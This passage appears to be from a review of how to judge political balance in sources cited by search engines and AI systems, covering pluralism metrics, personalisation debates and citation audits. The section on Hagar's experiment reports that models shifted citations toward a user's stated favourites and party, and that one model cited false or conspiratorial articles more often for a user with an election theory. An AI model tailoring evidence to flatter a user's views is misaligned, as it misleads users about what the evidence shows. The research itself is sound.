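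Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge problems with both approaches. Covering every answer considered reasonable creates false balance if that range is chosen badly, and one remedy they suggest is to state how much support or certainty each answer has. A model that matches a population will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. They also ask which population a general product such as ChatGPT should match, and note that nobody has data on how people would answer many open-ended questions.

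Several teams have since built tests of coverage. One is the OvertonScore, the proportion of perspectives in the Overton window that a response includes. Its developers based it on a study with 1,208 participants. Stray, Yang and colleagues object in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that this score always improves when a response adds perspectives, even though longer responses are harder to read. Another test, PluralEval, extracts individual opinions from real crowd discussions and groups similar ones. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a model then judges which of these groups an AI's response expresses.

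Grouping viewpoints raises the same difficulty as listing them. If researchers put "large job losses" and "small job losses" in one group, a response that mentions only one of them gets full credit, but if they separate the two, the same response gets half. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that the target depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them relevant or defensible, and how the researchers handled disagreement among the judges. These choices will matter more if developers use such scores in training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can teach even a small model to present several perspectives, and whoever lists those perspectives influences what the model learns to include.

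An AI can also cover every view but get their shares wrong. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews written by AI models with reviews by people. It counted a topic as covered if at least one AI review mentioned it, and separately measured how closely the spread of topics matched that of the human reviews. Models could do well on the first measure without doing well on the second. So an auditor who finds that an AI cites every side at least once learns little about whether it cites them in proportion.

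Stray and colleagues tested a different idea, that a response is neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it as highly and as equally as possible. They asked 7,434 Americans to each rate AI responses on four of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. One type of response had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides' approval of these responses differed by less than 5%. Participants' approval was less than 10% lower than for responses written entirely from their own side.

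This is good evidence that an equal split can satisfy both sides of a political argument. But the researchers chose issues on which American opinion was most divided, so proportional responses would have looked much like equal ones. They also chose questions about values and left out purely factual disputes, where people might approve of a wrong response. Participants rated the text of each response rather than its sources, and an AI could write a paragraph for each side from a single newspaper. Stray and colleagues note that their method could also aim for approval in proportion to each side's size, which would help on questions where one side is much larger.

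### Falsehoods, small minorities and newspapers

One objection to proportional representation is that it can include sources that make false claims. If 13% of adults believed that vaccines cause autism and the rest did not, a list of five sources chosen in proportion to public opinion would include one claiming that they do. An equal split would be worse, since it would include two or three.

One reply is to count specialists instead. Under the Sainte-Laguë method, a view that 3% of specialists hold gets its first slot only when the list reaches 17 sources, more than most AI answers need. Another reply is to remove unreasonable views before dividing up the slots, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. Both replies rely on expert judgement to decide what is false, so proportional representation is no longer a complete standard. It seems more useful for dividing sources among views that the evidence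 leaves open. For the minimum wage, an AI could use public opinion to decide how many sources to give each view on whether higher pay for some workers is worth other people losing their jobs.

Small minorities have the opposite complaint. In the example with three slots, an argument that 13% of people accept is left out. An AI could give every view a chance by drawing each source at random according to the population's shares. The 13% view would then appear in about 34% of three-source answers. But about 7% of answers would leave out the view that 58% of people hold, and a user who receives one of those answers doesn't benefit from sources being proportional on average across all answers.

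Reserving a slot for the strongest minority argument would probably work better. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill, who thought people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". Someone who wants to test an opinion gains more from a good argument they haven't heard than from a third source for a familiar one. The drawback is that the minority view gets a third of the citations instead of 13%. The AI could say how few people hold the view, although Koehler's experiments suggest that readers would still overestimate its support.

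Both rules also assume that a source has a viewpoint. A newspaper that opposes a higher minimum wage in its editorials may still report a study that found no job losses. An auditor who classified sources by outlet would count that report on the wrong side. Official employment statistics don't support either side until somebody interprets them.

An auditor can reduce these errors by classifying the page or passage that the AI cites instead of the outlet. PM-2's fractions of a seat are a reasonable way to count a page that presents several views. The auditor could also exclude sources that only supply facts both sides accept. If four of ten citations are official statistics, for example, only the other six need dividing between viewpoints. This takes more work and judgement than looking up a newspaper's politics, but a critic who knows only that seven of ten sources are left-leaning newspapers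 would still have to read the articles to find out which views the AI cited.

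## Should the user's own informed preferences be the standard?

In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann argued that a search engine is an adviser to the person searching. He was responding to two other views of Google. In the first, a search engine is a conduit that should bring each website the visitors it deserves, which is roughly what Foundem's founders wanted. In the second, it is an editor with its own opinions, and a website has no more right to a high ranking than a politician has to a newspaper's front page. Grimmelmann thought both views neglected the user. In his view, good results are the ones that help users achieve their own goals.

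Grimmelmann gives the example of a search for "tomato". One user may want tomato.com and another tomato.org, so neither site has a right to first place. But if Google knows that most people who type the word would prefer tomato.org and shows them tomato.com anyway, he calls the result dishonest, because Google has given advice it believes to be bad. He wants the law to require loyalty from search engines, as it does from lawyers and investment advisers. A loyal search engine would not let a conflict of interest shape its results, and it would not conceal important facts about how it produces them. Users could waive these duties, but only if they understood what they were agreeing to.

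The adviser view fits AI search systems even better, because an AI reads the pages on the user's behalf and cites only a few. Under this view, a café owner and a student can receive different sources on the minimum wage without either list being biased. But if the AI chose the café owner's sources because a publisher had paid for the citations, it would be disloyal even if the list matched the index, the economists and the public.

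Grimmelmann accepts that users' goals can be a poor guide. One user may search for how to build a hydrogen bomb, and helpful results could endanger other people. Another may search for "vaccination" and believe an anti-vaccine site because Google listed it. That user is happy with the result, but it probably didn't help them find out whether vaccines are safe.

### Clicks, requests and informed preferences

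"What the user wants" can mean at least three things. When a café owner clicks on a headline about restaurants closing after a wage rise, her choice shows what economists call a revealed preference. Her stated preference is what she asks for, such as academic studies only. Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew more, and it may differ from both. If she learned that all the academic studies covered large fast-food chains, she might prefer a survey of small cafés.

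*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) compared the news that Google showed people with the news they chose. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the search results Google showed them around the US elections of 2018 (about 105,000 pages of results from 276 people) and 2020 (about 228,000 pages from 459 people). The researchers gave each news site a leaning score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

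The table shows the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was slightly larger than the difference between The Washington Post and The New York Times, while the gap in what they visited was as large as the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in people's searches and demographics largely explained the small gap in what Google showed them. Unreliable news was rare, and in 2020 about 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable news that people followed from Google.

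If Google had matched its results to these choices, it would have shown partisans more partisan news. We can't tell from the study whether they would have wanted that on reflection. People click on headlines out of curiosity or anger, and sometimes to see what the other side is saying. They also tend to click results near the top, so clicks partly reflect the ranking. The measurements are also limited because the researchers scored whole sites instead of articles and recorded activity only on desktop computers. In 2018, the records of what people followed began before the extension was installed, so the first two rows for that year cover different periods.

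### Hagar's experiment with memories

Many AI products remember what users said in earlier conversations. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested whether these memories change the sources a model cites. He gave six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The questions covered the election's consequences, the likelihood of fraud, how voters could stay informed, recent stories about a Senate candidate, and which party would win the Senate.

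For each question, a search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory. The models saw a short excerpt from each article and could open the full text. Since the search results were fixed, any effect of a memory on the citations had to come from the model's choice among the articles.

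Each model answered each question ten times without a memory and ten times with each of nine short memories, for a total of 3,000 trials. The memory appeared in a hidden message just before the question, with no instruction about how to use it. One memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", was included to check whether irrelevant information would change the answers. Hagar shuffled the articles between repetitions, but compared each answer given with a memory to one given without a memory when the articles were in the same order.

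He measured political balance as the number of right-leaning articles among the first three citations minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of articles counted. Without a memory, all six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol, although the search results contained equally many articles from each side. The table shows how the memories changed the citations, averaged across the six models.

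| Memory about the user | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +33 points | 29 to 38 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +33 points | 28 to 37 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +39 points | 34 to 44 |
| Is a Republican | Political balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
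| Is a Democrat | Political balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Political balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | False or conspiratorial article cited | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

The memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect on average, and neither did memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker. American professors are mostly Democrats and brokers lean Republican, but the models apparently either did not infer a political preference from the user's job or did not act on it.

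Naming a favourite publisher had the largest effect. When the favourite leaned right, GPT-6 Luna cited it among the first three sources in 58% of answers, compared with 8% without the memory. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both did so in 78% of answers, compared with 24%. The effect was smaller for some Claude models, and Claude Opus 5.5's 12-point increase for left-leaning favourites could have been chance. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles even without a memory, so the memory mainly moved the favourite closer to the top. The GPT models cited only about three, so the memory often added an article they would have left out.

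The Republican memory had roughly the same effect as replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. All six models' citations moved to the right, but the change was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol (+0.24) and GPT-6 Astra (+0.13). The Democrat memory may have had a weaker effect because the citations already leaned left and had less room to move further that way.

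In the memory about distrust, the user was also "developing a theory" about problems with the integrity of the election, so the experiment can't show whether the distrust or the theory changed the citations. The increase in false or conspiratorial articles came mostly from Opus 5.5, which cited them in 54% of answers with the memory and 24% without it. Fable 5.1's rate rose from 6% to 20% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 26% to 20%, but both changes could have been chance. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. Across the five models other than Opus, the average increase was 1.6 percentage points.

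Hagar built his own test system to control the models' input, and commercial products may behave differently. The memories those products store are also longer and more varied than a sentence or two about a user.

### Would an informed user endorse the changes?

Someone who likes to read an outlet doesn't necessarily want an AI to cite it. For the question about election fraud, the right-leaning favourite was American Thinker, which publishes political commentary, and the left-leaning one was the Brennan Center for Justice. A reader might enjoy either and still prefer other evidence about fraud. If two articles are equally informative, citing the favourite first does little harm, and the user may find it easier to read. But when a model cites only three articles, the favourite may displace a better one, and an informed user would want to know what the model left out.

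The Republican memory is harder to judge. It moved GPT-6.1 Sol's balance from −0.36 to about −0.12, closer to an equal split between left and right. A Republican who knew this might well approve, but a Democrat who wanted a balanced list would have the same reason to, so the user's party doesn't justify giving the more balanced list only to Republicans. The user's party also doesn't affect which party is likely to win the Senate. It could reasonably matter for the question about how to stay informed, since a Republican may want to follow Republican candidates.

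An informed user would be least likely to endorse citing more false articles. A user who distrusts the mainstream media may want independent sources, but one developing a theory about the election has a particularly strong reason to avoid false evidence. But Hagar counted every citation of these articles, including those that criticised their claims. One of the articles falsely attributed a belief about the September 11 attacks to the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. The user had asked about recent stories that might affect his election, and a false story can do that, so citing it with a correction could be helpful, though citing it as evidence of his beliefs would mislead the user. The increase for Opus 5.5 may include both kinds of citation.

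One practical test is whether the user would still accept the choice if the AI explained it. An AI that says "I put Fox News first because you said you like it" gives the user a chance to object. Hagar points out that people often don't edit an AI's memories and don't know how much it has stored about them. Someone who is unaware of a memory can't have agreed to its effect on which sources the AI chooses.

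### Railton's better-informed self

Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. According to Railton, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and reasoning without mistakes. Norlin (1995), in a review of such theories, calls this imagined self an "Ideal Advisor", which is close to Grimmelmann's description of a good search engine.

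The theory's standard is what the informed self would want for the actual person. A café owner who knew everything about the minimum wage would not want to read about it, but she might want her actual self, who has ten minutes and no training in statistics, to read one clear review instead of six technical papers.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel doubts that one person could have all the knowledge the theory requires. To compare two lives properly, an adviser might have to know what each is like from the inside. That is sometimes impossible. Someone who vividly remembers living in a large city can't also know what it is like never to have known anything beyond a remote village. Choosing ten articles is much easier, since a person can read and compare them all. But a milder form of the problem remains, because an expert who has read everything on a subject may no longer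 be able to tell which article would make sense to a beginner.

Connie Rosati objects that even a perfectly informed adviser might lack authority over us. Norlin reports her argument that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Learning so much could change someone's character, and it isn't obvious why we should follow the preferences of the person they would become. Rosati also argues that people's ideals about who they want to be can conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the theory can count those ideals among a person's motives.

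This reply helps with the partisans in Robertson's study. Someone who mostly clicks on news from their own side may also want to be fair-minded, and an AI that looked only at their clicks would miss this. But the ideal has to be the user's own. An AI company could justify almost any selection by saying "you would want these sources if you knew more". That argument is more convincing if the company can tell users what they would need to know and they then agree.

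### Does the standard assume the answer?

An auditor has to decide what an informed café owner would know before predicting which sources she would choose. If she knows how the minimum wage affects employment, the auditor must know it too. An auditor who expects large job losses will predict that she would choose studies that found them, and one who expects no losses will predict that she would choose studies that found none. Both can sincerely say that they are respecting her informed preferences.

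The philosopher Jessie Munton raises a general form of this problem in *Answering machines* (2022). If we judge a search engine by how well it serves an ideal user, we have to say what makes the user ideal, and that requires a standard that doesn't come from users' preferences.

Defenders of informed preferences might reply that a selection is good because the informed user would prefer it. A passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, distinguishes this view from the view that informed preferences merely track something good independently of them. If they only track it, the standard is the sources' real merits, and the informed user's preferences are evidence of those merits. But if nothing beyond the preferences matters, it is unclear why more information should improve them.

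The best answer seems to be that false beliefs can keep users from reaching their own goals. The café owner wants to know whether she can afford another employee, and an unreliable study could lead her to hire someone she later has to dismiss. Her goal makes reliability important but does not determine which studies are reliable, so the standard depends partly on her and partly on facts about the sources.

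An auditor can reduce the problem by including only facts that can be checked without answering the user's question, such as who paid for a study, when it appeared, how many people it covered and whether the publisher has retracted it. For example, a parent who learned that the 2010 hepatitis B study had been retracted would probably not want an AI to cite it as evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The auditor can predict this without knowing whether vaccines cause autism.

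On the minimum wage, these facts would rule out some weak studies but leave good ones that disagree. An informed café owner could reasonably choose several different lists from these, so the standard would reject some selections without identifying a single best one. The auditor could also influence her choice by telling her that a trade association had funded one study, but not that a union had funded another. Deciding which facts she should know still takes judgement, even if each fact is easy to check.

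### Simpson's objection to personalisation

In 2012 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that search engines act as surrogate experts by directing people to those who know about a subject. *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool*, an Institute of Network Cultures blog post about his article, quotes his definition of objective results as those whose order is "a defensible judgement about the relative relevance" of the reports available online. Simpson concluded that personalisation, which gives people different results for the same query, threatens objectivity.

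In *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, De Villiers-Botha illustrates the argument with a search for important philosophers. One user's results might begin with reliable pages about German philosophers and another's with reliable pages about French ones. Few people look beyond the first results, so both users could end up with true beliefs but a poor understanding of the subject. The same would be true of a café owner who saw only sound studies that found job losses and a union organiser who saw only sound studies that found none.

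Simpson thought personalisation was especially risky because people already tend to favour information that confirms their beliefs. He said only "epistemic saints", who look for opposing views every time, would escape its effects. He advised users to turn personalisation off, and thought there was a preliminary case for regulating search engines because objectivity is a public good.

The blog post replies that some personalisation is just good advice. Someone who searches for restaurants usually wants nearby ones, and a beginner may need a different explanation from an expert. The post recommends that search engines keep personalising results but make their assumptions clear. This is a convincing argument against a complete ban, but it doesn't answer Simpson's main concern. A user's location changes which restaurants are useful to them, but their opinion about the minimum wage doesn't change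 how the policy affects employment. An AI can adapt to a user's situation without assuming that the user wants agreement.

Grimmelmann says the worry that personalised search traps people in bubbles conflicts with the common complaint that Google sends everyone to the same few popular sites. This is not a strong reply, because an AI could rely on a few famous outlets and still choose among them according to the user's politics. He also says that people enjoy discovering new things, and that forcing unwanted results on them would be much worse than a bubble.

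Grimmelmann's strongest reply is that a search engine is disloyal to a user if it draws the wrong conclusions from a few queries and distorts the user's preferences. A Republican who wanted a neutral overview of the Senate race but received a partisan one could complain that the results didn't match their own preferences, without appealing to Simpson's idea of objectivity. He suggests that the law might require search engines to offer a non-personalised mode. But this protects only users who want a neutral overview, and Simpson would also worry about those who are happy with a one-sided list.

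Robertson and colleagues found little sign that Google was giving partisans very different news in 2018 and 2020. Hagar's experiment suggests the concern may be more serious for AI systems with memories, since a single sentence changed which sources the models cited first.

De Villiers-Botha argues that Simpson underestimated the danger of personalisation. Simpson assumed that Google had a commercial interest in returning reliable results because they would attract more users. She replies that a business funded by advertising profits from showing people what they want, which may not be reliable. Personalisation could therefore give people false beliefs as well as a partial view of the truth, and users would struggle to notice. Opus 5.5's citations of false articles may be an example, depending on how many of the citations were critical of the articles.

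### Munton's standards beyond the user

Munton argues that some standards for search apply whatever the user wants. *Answering machines* discusses a 2011 search by the scholar Safiya Noble, who typed "black girls" while looking for activities to do with her nieces. The top results were all highly sexualised pages. A defender of the search engine could say that it gave most people who typed those words what they wanted. Munton replies that those people were probably far outnumbered by black women and girls, whose interests the results did not serve.

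On Munton's account, a search is a question, and a page is relevant if it helps to rule out possible answers. When someone asks how a higher minimum wage affects employment, the possible answers include a large fall, a small fall, no change and an increase. A careful study can make some of these much less likely. An article that says only that restaurant owners are worried does little to distinguish between them. The study should therefore come first, even if the user would prefer the article.

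Someone who favours informed preferences can reply that Noble's case supports their view, because she was a user and the results failed to meet her own goal. The case counts against giving every user what the majority clicks, but not against working out what a particular user would want. This reply seems right. Munton's account also gives the user an important role, because relevance depends on the question they are asking.

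But a search engine often has to guess what a user is asking, and its guess can affect other people. Munton argues that repeatedly treating "black girls" as a request for pornography makes other information about them harder to find and can change how society thinks of them. A user who wanted pornography might be satisfied, but the girls and their families would still have reason to object. Grimmelmann's adviser view can accommodate this objection only by adding limits that protect other people, as it does when a user wants to build a bomb. Munton agrees that standards of knowledge alone can't settle how to interpret every ambiguous search, and that ethical and practical standards matter too.

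These arguments support giving users more say over what question the AI answers than over what evidence it includes. The café owner may ask for one side's arguments, but if she asks whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, the list should include a strong study that found no job losses, even if she would prefer not to read it.

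## Which baselines do audits of search and AI answers use?

Auditors rarely know enough about users to work out their informed preferences, so they usually count the sources and look up a political score for each one. The verdict then depends on where the score puts the political centre and what mix of sources the auditors consider fair.

### Google and the 96%

In August 2018, Paula Bolyard, an editor at a conservative website, searched for "Trump" in Google's News tab and classified the first 100 results. According to PJ Media's *96 Percent of My Google Search Results for 'Trump' News* (2018), left-leaning outlets supplied 96% of them. CNN supplied nearly 29%, while The Wall Street Journal had three results and Fox News two. Three days later, President Trump repeated the 96% figure in a tweet and called the results "RIGGED", as Fortune (2018) reported.

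Bolyard took her labels from a chart by Sharyl Attkisson, a former CBS correspondent. Jacobson (2018) pointed out in *No, 96% of Google news stories on Trump aren’t from left-wing outlets* that the chart placed Reuters, the Associated Press, the three big broadcast networks and The New York Times on the left. These organisations produce much of the original news in the United States, so a high percentage was almost inevitable. Attkisson called the chart subjective. Bolyard replied that outlets such as CNN and The New York Times do lean left, especially in their coverage of the president. Bolyard and Jacobson could both be right, because an outlet can be to the left of the average voter and still be near the middle of the American press.

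Her search term may have mattered too. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2025) added "Trump" or "Biden" to each of 57 debate topics. Adding "Trump" shifted the results towards left-leaning sources on Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News.

Even if someone rejects Attkisson's chart, Fox News and The Wall Street Journal supplied only five of the 100 results. A critic who calls that too few has to say how many they should have supplied. PJ Media quoted a marketing company, Can I Rank, whose baseline was an equal split. The company had found no right-leaning sites among the top results for several terms, including "minimum wage", and complained that Google did not return "results equally distributed across the entire political spectrum".

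CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) used the supply of news as a baseline. Researchers at Northwestern University checked Google's Top Stories box once a minute for more than 200 searches in November 2017. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 62.4% of the appearances and right-leaning ones for 11.3%, while the rest had no rating. The researchers then ran the same searches in GDELT, a database of news articles, and found 2.2 left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one, compared with 3.2 in Top Stories. (The ratio of appearances was about 5.5, so the 3.2 presumably counts each article once.) By this standard, most of the lean was already in the supply, and Google added to it. AllSides' *Audit Finds Evidence of Google's Bias Toward These Media Outlets* (2019) used the same audit to support its finding that Google News was 65% biased towards the left.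 That use of the audit attributes the whole lean to Google.

Another baseline is popularity. Techdirt's *Actual Research On Political Bias In Search Results Would Be Useful* reported that the left-wing sites in Bolyard's study published more and attracted more links than the right-wing ones, and concluded that Google favoured large, popular sites rather than a political side. Size and popularity explain the political lean but don't show that it was fair, because links can preserve an old advantage, as they did for American websites in the early 2000s.

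### Equal treatment and deserved shares

*Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019), a Stanford study, compared candidates instead of outlets. The team searched Google every day for six months for everyone running for federal office in 2018, and collected over 4 million links. The leanings of the sources were largely similar for Democratic and Republican candidates, but differed substantially between incumbents and challengers. Most of the news sources were centrist, with a slight tilt to the centre-left, according to Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find* (2019). *Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 20.1 million pages of Google results from late 2020, and found no significant difference between searches for Democratic and Republican members of Congress.

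Google could pass this test while showing mostly left-leaning outlets, as long as it showed them equally for both parties' candidates. It could also treat users equally and still favour certain outlets. In a test that The Conversation describes, Google News gave liberals and conservatives similar recommendations, but 49% of them were for five organisations, including CNN and The New York Times. These studies are good evidence against one kind of unequal treatment, but they don't contradict Bolyard's count, and they are of little use to someone who thinks outlets deserve equal treatment.

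The Economist tried to estimate what share of Google's links each outlet deserved. *Google rewards reputable reporting over left-wing politics, Economist study finds* (Carbone, 2019) explains that the magazine collected 175,000 links by searching for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history. It then built a model to predict each outlet's share of the links from the outlet's popularity on social media, how often it covered the topic, fact-checkers' ratings, Pulitzer prizes and a poll on which sources Americans trust. If Google favoured a site for political reasons, that site should have received more links than the model predicted.

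The model predicted that The New York Times would receive 9.2% of the links and Fox News 2.6%, but they received 7.7% and 3.2%. The Times therefore got 2.4 links for every Fox News link, compared with a predicted 3.5. This is a lean to the left relative to equal shares for the two outlets, but a slight lean to the right relative to the model's prediction.

The predictions are only as fair as the measures of accuracy they rely on. James Tozer of The Economist, quoted by Gizmodo, acknowledged that the model could be skewed if Pulitzer judges or fact-checkers are. A critic who distrusts those judges and fact-checkers can accept that Google's results roughly match their judgements and conclude that they all share the same bias. Google says the Stanford and Economist studies "demonstrated there is no political bias" in its results, but neither study supports a claim that strong.

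The audits also used different searches and different parts of Google, so baselines don't explain every difference in their conclusions. But even with the same search results, different baselines could have led to conflicting conclusions.

### Where leaning scores put zero

On a scale like Attkisson's, zero is whatever the rater considers the political centre. An audience score avoids asking a rater and instead measures who shares links to a site. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, calculated such scores for more than 129,000 websites. They matched over 1.5 million Twitter users to American voter records and examined the links those users shared between 2011 and 2022. A site's score is

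P = (r − d) / (r + d)

where *r* is the proportion of Republicans who shared the site and *d* is the proportion of Democrats. Like the earlier scores that Robertson and colleagues used for Google's results, it runs from −1 for Democrats to 1 for Republicans. A score of 0 means that members of both parties were equally likely to share the site. CNN scores −0.132, which means that Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to share it.

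Zero on this scale is the midpoint between two American parties, and independents have no effect on it. If Republicans stopped sharing a newspaper, its score would move to the left even if its articles stayed the same.

The formula also doesn't adjust for how many sites each party shares. Yang and colleagues found that Democrats shared links to 74.9 different sites on average and Republicans to 54.5. A site that made up the same fraction of each party's sharing would therefore score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or about −0.16. If an auditor treated that score as the centre, CNN would be slightly to its right.

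Robertson and colleagues also note that people sometimes share an article to denounce it, so sharing doesn't always indicate approval. Their scores covered only 21.7% of the news sites they had identified.

The choice of score matters less when researchers compare groups of results with one another. Moving the centre of a scale shifts every group equally, so the differences between them don't change. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) applied several leaning scores to the same search results. The estimates varied, but the overall conclusion was still that the political leaning of a user's location affected the results more than the leaning of their search and browsing history.

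### AI systems measured against Google and Bing

Many audits of AI search use an ordinary search engine as the baseline rather than define an ideal selection of sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI systems. Most were questions that Google suggested for trending search terms. The rest were the trending terms themselves and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora.

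The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites per answer, while the search engines returned an average of 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini in 38%. Of all the websites in the study, 38% appeared in both AI answers and search results, and 37% appeared only in AI answers.

The 37% may overstate how often AI systems find sites that search engines miss, because the researchers collected only the first page of search results. A site on Google's second page could therefore count as unique to AI. The researchers also compared six pooled AI systems with two search engines, and a larger group tends to include more unusual sites. Even if someone rejects Google and Bing as a standard, the overlap shows that people who switch to AI search will see many sources different from the ones they saw before. It gives no reason to think those sources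 are better or worse.

When an AI system and a search engine shared a website for the same query, the site was most often the search engine's first result. First place accounted for 23.3% of the shared sites on Bing and 14.5% on Google. An even spread over ten results would put 10% in each position, so the preference for Google's top result was fairly modest.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the sites' popularity using Tranco, a ranking of websites by traffic in which a lower number means more visitors.

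| System | Mean rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 41,428 | 746 |
| Bing | 48,125 | 2,412 |
| ChatGPT | 40,442 | 713 |
| Grok | 42,847 | 2,507 |
| Google AI Mode | 43,119 | 1,809 |
| Perplexity | 48,208 | 1,362 |
| Gemini | 64,121 | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 69,054 | 3,912 |

They concluded that every AI system except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites than the search engines did, which is true if Google is the baseline. Compared with Bing, only Gemini and Copilot clearly cited less popular sites, and ChatGPT and AI Mode cited more popular ones. The choice of baseline also mattered in the dispute over using Bing to judge Google.

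For political leanings, the researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets from −10 (left) to 10 (right). All six AI systems and both search engines had mean and median scores below zero. For Gemini, 6.4% of the rated sites scored below −5, which is far to the left. If the raters put the centre too far to the right, that could explain the overall lean to the left, but it wouldn't explain the differences between the systems.

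The study's measure of neutrality depends much more on the centre. The researchers averaged the scores of the sources in each answer and checked how often the average was zero. Grok did worst, with 16% of its answers at zero. By this measure, an answer that cites one outlet at −8 and another at 8 is neutral, but one that cites a single outlet at −0.5 isn't.

The credibility scores came from the same website. On a scale from −10 to 10, Wikipedia scored −0.9. Gemini's sources scored lowest of all the systems', and 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia. Bing's sources scored highest, partly because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which scored 6.3. Someone who trusts Wikipedia more than these raters do could reject the conclusion that Gemini's sources are the least credible and accept only that it often cites Wikipedia.

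### The news outlets that AI systems cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) applied the DomainDemo scores to AI answers from a website where people put a question to two AI models and choose the better response. Between March and May 2025, the website recorded about 24,000 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

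Yang counted an outlet as left-leaning if it scored below −0.33 and right-leaning if it scored above 0.33. A score of 0.33 means Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to share the outlet. The table shows each group's share of the news citations.

| Company | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |
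| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |

(Yang's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows add up to about 100% only in this order.)

Yang describes a "pronounced liberal bias" and notes that left-leaning and centre outlets together supplied over 98% of the news citations. That figure adds the centre to the left, as Attkisson's chart did. Adding the centre to the right instead gives between 74% and 86%, so the same method could support a claim of conservative bias. The ratio of left to right is better evidence. Even for Perplexity, where it was lowest, left-leaning outlets received about 20 times as many citations as right-leaning ones.

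The size of the left-leaning group depends heavily on which bias scores are used. Reuters supplied 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Yang's scores put both agencies in the centre, while Attkisson's chart puts them on the left. Counting both as left-leaning would raise the left-leaning share of OpenAI's citations from 14.5% to 49.5%.

Yang's study shows that AI systems rarely cited the outlets that Republicans on Twitter were much more likely than Democrats to share, and this finding doesn't depend on treating the midpoint between the two parties as the centre. The pattern persisted when Yang took account of the type of question. But Yang didn't compare the citations with the news available on each question, so the models may have had few right-leaning articles to choose from. Hagar's experiment avoided this problem by giving every model the same articles,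 with equal numbers from left and right. Yang's scores for the outlets were also three years old by the time of the study, since the Twitter data ended in April 2022.

Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one of them. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets was significantly associated with the user's choice. An auditor who took users' choices as the baseline would therefore have no evidence that the sources ought to lean differently. But many users may not have looked at the citations, so their votes are weak evidence of what they would want if well informed.

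### Scholarly references compared with the literature

Naser's March 2026 audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared the papers that AI models recommend with academic publishing as a whole. Naser asked ten models for references in four fields, including biomedical research and structural engineering, without letting them search the web. The models produced 69,557 references, and Naser could confirm that 40,529 were real.

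The audit found that the models favoured open-access papers, which anyone can read for free. These made up between 77.3% and 91.8% of the confirmed references, depending on the model. Naser compares this with a typical range of 50% to 55% for published research, but gives no source for that range. The models also favoured highly cited papers. The median citation count of recommended papers ranged from 359 to over 1,100. Naser puts field medians at 50 to 100, also without a source.

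These comparisons use a random sample of the literature as the baseline, but Naser asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. A typical paper is neither influential nor seminal, so a model that recommended typical papers would not have met the request. A fairer baseline for the open-access figures would be the proportion of free papers among influential work in the same four fields. Naser counted only confirmed references, so the figures could also be inflated if databases make free papers easier to confirm.

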